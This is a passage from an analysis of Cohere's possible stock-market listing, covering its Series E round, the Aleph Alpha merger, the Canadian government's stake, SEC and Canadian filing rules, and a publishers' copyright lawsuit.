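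The merger will take Cohere above 1,000 employees, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become Cohere's chief operating officer, and Aleph Alpha co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer. Cohere would probably want at least a few quarters under the new management before asking public investors to trust its forecasts.

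The deal also weakens a usual argument for going public, that a listed company can buy others with its own shares, because Aleph Alpha's owners accepted shares they can't sell on an exchange. They may have been unusually willing because Schwarz was about to invest in Cohere anyway, and a seller with no such plans might insist on cash.

It is less clear whether Cohere has completed its other acquisitions. In October it announced a plan to buy Aisle, a Czech startup that uses AI for cybersecurity. Rieger wrote that Cohere had "bought" the company that month, but Cohere described a proposed acquisition and a letter of intent, which normally comes before a binding contract. Cohere has also announced an expansion of its platform with Aisle and a company called cubic, but the announcement's heading doesn't establish that it has completed either purchase. Rieger's later count of four European acquisitions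 in 2026 therefore probably includes some deals that had not closed.

### The Series E

On 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced the "initial close" of its Series E, its fifth lettered funding round. Cohere aims to raise up to C$7 billion, which it calls the largest private financing ever raised by a Canadian technology company. Schwarz leads the round. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) lists the new investors as Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Government of Canada. Inovia, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures, an investment arm of the oil company Aramco, had invested before.

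The reported valuations differ only in currency and in whether they include the new money.

| | US dollars | Canadian dollars, at C$1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $20.5 billion | C$28.7 billion |
| New money, if Cohere reaches its target | $5 billion | C$7 billion |
| Value including the new money | $25.5 billion | C$35.7 billion |

*Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) gives the valuation as "$36 billion", which is the table's bottom right figure, in Canadian dollars, rounded. Reading it as US dollars would overstate the valuation by about 40 percent. If Cohere raised only $3 billion of new money, the valuation in the bottom row would fall to $23.5 billion, or C$32.9 billion.

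It isn't clear whether the $20.5 billion already counts the shares promised to Aleph Alpha's owners. If it does, and those owners get 10 percent, investors valued Cohere alone at about $18.5 billion, a slightly lower multiple of its own ARR than the headline valuation implies.

Cohere has not disclosed the size of the first close, but Chadwick's "most of it" means more than $2.5 billion if he meant the full target. Canada and Schwarz together account for up to $1.74 billion, so the other investors would have had to commit at least $760 million. Cohere won't receive all the committed money at once, because Canada will pay in stages.

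Cohere seems to have increased its target late. Soltys noted that in September the *Globe and Mail* had reported talks about raising $2 to $3 billion. The first close may therefore be roughly the round Cohere was negotiating then, with the remaining $2 billion or so open to other investors at the same price. Cohere did something similar in 2024, when it secured $450 million first and kept talking to other investors.

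Other companies have also found private money for sovereign AI. In September 2026, the French developer Mistral announced a €3 billion round that valued it at €21 billion (C$33.7 billion), including the new money. When Gomez announced the Canadian investment, he said, "We now have the largest AI company outside the United States and China". If he meant by valuation, Cohere must raise about C$5 billion of its C$7 billion target to pass Mistral. By revenue, the claim looked doubtful in February, when Hemmadi judged Cohere to be smaller than Mistral.

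### What Canada gets for C$1.6 billion

Canada has committed to buy up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) of Cohere's shares. At the full C$35.7 billion valuation, that is about 4.5 percent of the company. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out what Cohere promised in return:

- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
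- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- continued Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships and openings for students and recent graduates
- further work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government will pay in stages and expects regular reports on jobs and investment. It has not published the size of each payment or what Cohere must achieve to receive it.

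None of these promises rules out an American IPO. Shopify, another Canadian company, listed in New York and Toronto in 2015 and kept its headquarters in Canada. The October list does not cover who may own Cohere, although the company promised in April to remain Canadian-owned. Unless the government restricted ownership in the unpublished terms, Cohere has more freedom to sell shares to Americans than the April promise suggested.

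If each of the jobs cost C$200,000 a year in pay and overheads (an invented but plausible figure), a thousand would cost C$200 million, or about $143 million, roughly half of Cohere's estimated revenue for the year to September 2026. Cohere would probably have hired many of these people anyway, but its public deadline now leaves it less room to cut costs if it wants to show a profit before a listing.

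### The argument over the stake

According to *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Riehl, 2026), the investment is probably the federal government's largest ever in the shares of a single private technology company. It is three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which the government set up to take stakes in many smaller companies. Critics asked why one company should get so much, and whether the government should choose which companies to back at all. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, argued that the deal undermined the case for strategic government investment.

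François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, answered that scale matters in strategic industries and that other countries support their own AI companies. He called Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do" (Nichols, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). The prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside private investors.

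Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz joining the same round is decent evidence for Carney's claim, but it isn't conclusive because they also have business reasons to support Cohere. Nvidia sells processors to AI developers, and Bell is a Cohere customer. A better test would be whether Canada bought the same shares on the same terms as the private investors, but the government has not said whether it did.

Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, an advocacy group, raised a different problem. The government now owns part of Cohere, funds it, buys from it and regulates it. Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, put her point to Evan Solomon, the AI minister. Solomon has defended stakes like this one as a way to keep AI companies in Canada, after the chip designers Taalas and Tenstorrent were sold to foreign buyers or moved to the United States. He said it was his job to give such companies reasons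 to stay.

That is a reasonable case for investing, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Riehl reported that venture capitalists still had questions about the milestones Cohere must meet and how much control the government has. Future shareholders would have the same questions. If Canada can withhold payments when Cohere misses a jobs target, or veto a move abroad, those rights would affect what the shares are worth.

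Politics may also make Cohere more cautious about when it lists. Nobody can look up the value of Canada's stake now, but if Cohere went public at half the price Canada paid, newspapers could report a loss of up to C$800 million that day. Ministers who have called the company a champion would probably prefer it to wait for a better price.

### Whether the money delays a listing

The Series E makes a listing much less urgent. Cohere has not published the losses that determine how long the money will last, but its announced plans give some idea. According to Trinh, the company intends to spend C$4 billion (about $2.9 billion) on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, or a little under $600 million a year. That total presumably includes the C$1.7 billion promised to the government.

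If Cohere raises the full $5 billion, it can pay for the whole plan and have about $2.1 billion left. If it has only slightly more than $2.5 billion, the plan alone would use up the new money during 2031. Gross profit of about $200 million a year, based on a 70 percent margin on its estimated revenue, would help to cover the shortfall, but Cohere also has to pay its sales staff and existing researchers. Either way, it should be able to get through 2027 without another large fundraising, unless its losses are far larger than its plans suggest.

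That extra time is valuable because, at Anthropic's early December multiple of ARR, Cohere wouldn't be worth $20.5 billion until around the end of 2027, even if its recent growth continues. If Cohere listed before then, it would probably get a lower price, and with this much money available it has little reason to accept one.

The same financing also creates pressure to list later. In its next round, Cohere would have to find investors willing to value it at more than $25.5 billion when it may still be losing money. Few private investors can put in several billion dollars at that valuation. Cohere relied on the Canadian government for up to 23 percent of this round's target, and Canada may not want to do that again. If Cohere needs another $5 billion for computing in 2028 or 2029, going public would be the obvious way to raise it.

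Early investors will also want to sell. Someone who held 1 percent of Cohere in June 2023 had a stake worth $22 million. After the share issues since then and the Aleph Alpha merger, that person would hold roughly 0.75 percent, worth about $150 million at the October price. A venture fund with that gain can't yet pay it out to its own backers. Funds that invested in Cohere's first years will reach the end of the usual ten-year fund life around 2030. Employee stock options also commonly expire after ten years, so the oldest could start to lapse in about 2029.

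Many of the other shareholders can wait for a listing. Cohere has more than 60 investors, by a CB Insights count that Trinh cites, including pension funds, which invest for decades, and companies that also do business with Cohere. Canada's conditions run to 2030. These investors would probably like a listing eventually, but most of them don't have to return money by a fixed date.

Early and late investors could also disagree about the price. If Cohere listed at $10 billion, a fund that bought at a $2.2 billion valuation would still make a large profit, while an investor from October 2026 would lose more than half its money. Cohere has not published the contracts that would determine whose view prevails.

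### Rights that investors may have in an IPO

Late-stage investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company. In an IPO, preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones and lose that protection. Investors therefore often negotiate rights that apply when a company lists:

- **A minimum price.** The preferred shares convert automatically only if the IPO is above an agreed price or size. Below it, the company needs the investors' consent.
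- **A ratchet.** If the IPO price is too low, the company gives the investors extra shares to make up for some or all of the loss. Square, an American payments company, issued about $93 million of extra shares for this reason when it listed in 2015.
- **A deadline.** If the company has not listed by a certain date, the investors can demand their money back or a better deal.

A minimum price or a ratchet would make Cohere slower to list below $20.5 billion, because doing so would require permission or dilute existing shareholders. A deadline would push it to list even in a poor market.

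Cohere's Series E contracts may contain any of these, and the first is so common that its absence would be surprising. But neither the Canadian government's announcement nor the press coverage of the round mentions a right tied to an IPO. The closest hint is the phrase "structured financing", which could equally refer to how Schwarz pays. There is no public evidence that any investor can force Cohere to list by a particular date.

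## What a listing would require and how long it would take

Cohere has almost no time left to list in 2026. American rules require at least 15 days between a company's public filing and the start of its investor roadshow. If Cohere filed on Monday 7 December, it could not start its roadshow until 22 December. A listing in the first half of 2027 is possible, especially if Cohere has already sent regulators a confidential draft. But the merger with Aleph Alpha has probably added months of accounting work.

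### From the audit to the first trade

Cohere would first need to prepare accounts that meet the audit standards for listed companies. Private companies' audits often don't meet these standards, so the auditors may have to redo their work for earlier years. Cohere should qualify as an emerging growth company, a category for newly public companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. It would therefore need two years of accounts for an American IPO, instead of the three required of larger companies.

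Cohere would also have to choose its investment banks, which check a company's claims carefully because investors can sue them too if the prospectus is misleading. But Cohere could submit its first confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator, before it formally hires any. Skadden's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025) explains that a company may leave the banks' names out of that draft.

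A draft registration statement should be "substantially complete", according to the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). A company can omit figures it reasonably expects not to need when it files publicly. If Cohere submitted a draft now and planned to publish it next spring, it could leave out its 2024 figures, because the final prospectus would cover 2025 and 2026.

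SEC staff usually send their first comments after about four weeks. The company then revises and resubmits the draft, often several times, so the review commonly takes two or three months. The staff would almost certainly ask Cohere how it calculates annual recurring revenue (ARR). They might also ask about sales through partners, which caused a dispute over AI developers' accounts this year. Anthropic reportedly counts everything customers pay through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, according to FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic complete its IPO*. If a customer paid a cloud provider $100 for Cohere's models and Cohere received $80, Cohere's revenue could be either amount, depending on the contract.

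The SEC publishes its comments and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after the prospectus takes effect (Dunshee, 2026, *Draft Registration Statements*), so investors don't see them until after the IPO.

Once the SEC's staff have few questions left, the company publishes its prospectus and earlier drafts, waits the required 15 days and begins the roadshow, which lasts one or two weeks. Before the roadshow, it can talk privately with large institutions to test their interest. When the roadshow ends, the SEC declares the prospectus effective, the company and its banks set the price, usually that evening, and trading starts the next morning. For another 25 days, the company has to correct the prospectus if important facts change, according to Peinsipp, Avina and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the American firm Cooley who want the SEC to drop this requirement.

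### Attempts to change the 15-day rule

The SEC has kept the 15-day wait so far in 2026. In the spring, members of an SEC advisory committee suggested shortening or abolishing it so that smaller companies could list while markets were favourable, according to Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026). But on 8 September the SEC repeated the condition when it opened confidential review to issuers of asset-backed securities (bonds backed by loans or similar assets).

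Congress has considered two changes. The INVEST Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let a company publish its prospectus as little as 10 days before the prospectus takes effect, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Cohere could then, in principle, file on 7 December and start trading on 18 December. A Senate bill from June, available on GovInfo, would instead write the 15-day wait into law for all companies. Neither bill appears to have become law.

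### The calendar from 7 December

The New York exchanges close early on Christmas Eve and stay shut on Christmas Day. A five-working-day roadshow starting on 22 December would therefore end on 29 December, and Cohere could start trading the next day. If it filed on 8 December, it could still start trading on 31 December. If it filed any later, it would have to cut the roadshow below five days to list in 2026.

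That is the legal minimum, but hardly any company would choose to list in the last week of the year, because many fund managers are on holiday and few want to make large new investments then. The table shows when Cohere would start trading if it took as long as other companies did.

| Step taken on 7 December 2026 | Speed | First day of trading |
|---|---|---|
| Public filing | 15-day wait and five-day roadshow | 30 December 2026 |
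| Public filing | Anthropic in 2026, 24 days | 31 December 2026 |
| Public filing | Median of 22 large American IPOs, 27.5 days to pricing | About 5 January 2027 |
| Public filing | Shopify in 2015, 37 days | 13 January 2027 |
| First confidential draft | Anthropic in 2026, 171 days | 27 May 2027 |

The median comes from FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO pricing date*, which covers IPOs from 2019 to 2026. The dates in the first four rows assume that Cohere has already finished a confidential review. If it hasn't submitted a draft, the last row is a better guide, though Anthropic's accounts were much larger and Cohere might get through the review faster.

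The listing date also depends on how recent Cohere's accounts are. If its financial year ends in December and it files as an American company would, it can rely on its September 2026 results only until about mid-February. After that, it needs audited accounts for all of 2026, which might take until March or April. Cohere could therefore list in January or early February if it is nearly ready now, or wait until spring.

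### The American forms open to a Canadian company

Cohere has promised to stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. By doing so, it could still use two forms for a New York listing that American companies can't use.

| Form | Who can use it | Whether Cohere could |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Any company | Yes |
| F-1 | Foreign private issuers | Probably |
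| F-10 | Canadian companies with a year of reporting to a Canadian regulator and at least $75 million of shares in public hands | Only after listing in Canada |

A company from outside the United States counts as a foreign private issuer unless Americans hold more than half of its votes and it also has most of its assets, its main administration, or a majority of its directors or executives in the United States. Cohere is run from Toronto, so it would probably qualify even if Americans bought most of the shares in its IPO, unless most of its directors or executives are Americans.

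Form F-1 would let Cohere use international accounting standards, and after listing it wouldn't have to publish full quarterly reports under American rules. But its January job advert mentioned S-1 filings and quarterly results. Whoever wrote the advert may have used "S-1" loosely, or Cohere may want to report as American companies do, which would make it easier for analysts to compare it with them.

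Proposed rule changes would make the S-1 route more attractive. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting newly listed domestic companies use a short prospectus to sell additional shares during their first year, according to the Canadian law firm Torys (2026). These companies would also get five years of lighter requirements whatever their size, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework*. Under current rules, a company worth as much as Cohere could lose most of that relief soon after its first year. But Torys' *SEC proposes major reforms impacting US domestic reporting issuers* (2026) reports that the proposals would leave requirements for foreign private issuers largely unchanged.

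The SEC has also asked whether its definition of a foreign private issuer is too broad, though it had proposed no formal change when Troutman Pepper Locke's *Foreign Private Issuers* was published. One idea was to require a listing on a major foreign exchange. If the SEC adopted that requirement, a Toronto listing could protect Cohere's access to Form F-1.

### Listing in Toronto, or in both countries

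Provincial regulators approve prospectuses in Canada, and Cohere would deal mainly with the Ontario Securities Commission. Since 2020 Canadian regulators have offered a confidential review much like the American one. The company sends a draft, answers comments and then publishes a preliminary prospectus. After marketing the shares, it files a final prospectus. To sell to the public in Quebec, it also needs a French version.

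In 2025, Canadian regulators also dropped the requirement for a third year of annual financial statements in IPO prospectuses, according to Davies' *Governance Insights 2026*, so Cohere could prepare the same two years of statements for both countries.

In a joint listing, the company files with American and Canadian regulators at about the same time, sells the shares at one price and lists them on exchanges in both countries. Shopify did this in 2015, with a Form F-1 in the United States and a nearly identical prospectus in Canada. Investors can buy a share on one exchange and sell it on the other, so prices stay close after converting the currency. The American 15-day wait would still apply, and the two regulators might ask different questions. A delay in either review would hold up the whole offering.

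Cohere could also list in Toronto first and add New York later. Lightspeed, a Montréal software company, listed in Toronto in March 2019 and in New York in September 2020. By the second listing, Lightspeed could use Form F-10, which relies mostly on Canadian disclosure and usually avoids a full SEC review. About 52 companies use the form each year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Eyes Extension for Canadian Stock Registration Form* (2026).

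The government wants to keep Cohere Canadian, so a Toronto-first listing would suit it, but the company would have to raise its first public money in a much smaller market than New York's. Gomez has called access to capital the main constraint on where Cohere lists, so a joint offering or New York alone seems more likely.

### Whether Cohere has already filed

Cohere does not appear to have filed a public prospectus. A filing would make the news within hours, and Rieger mentioned none in a 23 November article about whether Cohere would follow Anthropic onto the stock market. This evidence is press coverage. Searching EDGAR and SEDAR+, the US and Canadian online archives where anyone can read public prospectuses, would be a firmer check.

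Neither archive would show a confidential draft. The SEC keeps drafts private during its review, and companies decide whether to announce them. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Anthropic announced its draft in June. Cohere could have submitted one months ago without announcing it. News of drafts from well-known companies often leaks, so the absence of such news is slight evidence that Cohere hasn't submitted one.

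If Cohere files publicly, it will have to publish its confidential drafts. Outsiders could then see when it began the process, and whether a draft was already under review when Gomez called the timing uncertain in November.

### Accounts for Aleph Alpha

An American prospectus must include separate audited accounts for any large business that the company has recently bought or is likely to buy. One of the SEC's tests compares the purchase price with the buyer's total assets. If the price exceeds 20 percent of those assets, the company may need to include one year of the acquired business's accounts, and if it exceeds 40 percent, two years. If it exceeds 50 percent, the company must include the accounts even if the deal hasn't closed.

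Aleph Alpha's owners were due to receive Cohere shares worth about $2 billion, based on figures reported in April. Cohere almost certainly had far less than $4 billion in assets at the end of 2025, since it had raised only $1.1 billion in its previous three financings, so the shares would be worth more than half its assets. To list, Cohere would therefore probably need two years of audited accounts from Aleph Alpha, as well as combined figures for the two companies as if they had already merged.

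Preparing Aleph Alpha's accounts for a Cohere listing could take months. Aleph Alpha probably keeps its books under German rules, which differ from both American and international standards, so accountants would have to convert or reconcile the figures. The auditors might also need to repeat some of their earlier work.

Cohere can ask the SEC to accept less, and the SEC promises to consider each company's circumstances. Cohere could also wait until its own audited accounts have included Aleph Alpha for a full financial year, after which separate accounts for Aleph Alpha are no longer necessary. If the merger closes by the end of 2026, that would be in early 2028, when Cohere finishes its 2027 accounts.

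Cohere's smaller acquisitions are less likely to cause a delay, but a long series of them can also create extra work because the SEC adds small acquisitions together when it decides what a prospectus must include.

### The publishers' lawsuit

In February 2025 a group of North American media companies, including Forbes and the *Toronto Star*, sued Cohere in a federal court in New York. They allege that Cohere copied their articles without permission to develop and run its AI, and that its products reproduce articles or summarise them so closely that readers don't need the originals. They also accuse it of attributing invented articles to them. Cohere asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, but the judge refused in November 2025. In February 2026 BetaKit reported that Cohere denied the allegations. The suit's status in December 2026 is unclear, but the court's docket would show any settlement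 or later ruling.

If the suit is still open, Cohere's prospectus would have to explain what a defeat could cost, which is hard to estimate. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Cohere could therefore owe between $750,000 and $150 million for every 1,000 articles infringed. A court could also order it to change its products, which might cost more than the damages.

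Lawyers might need a few weeks to write the disclosure, but they can do it while the auditors work, so the lawsuit alone probably wouldn't delay a listing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, and investors still bought its shares. But Cohere has much less money to pay a large award, and might prefer to settle before it starts meeting investors.
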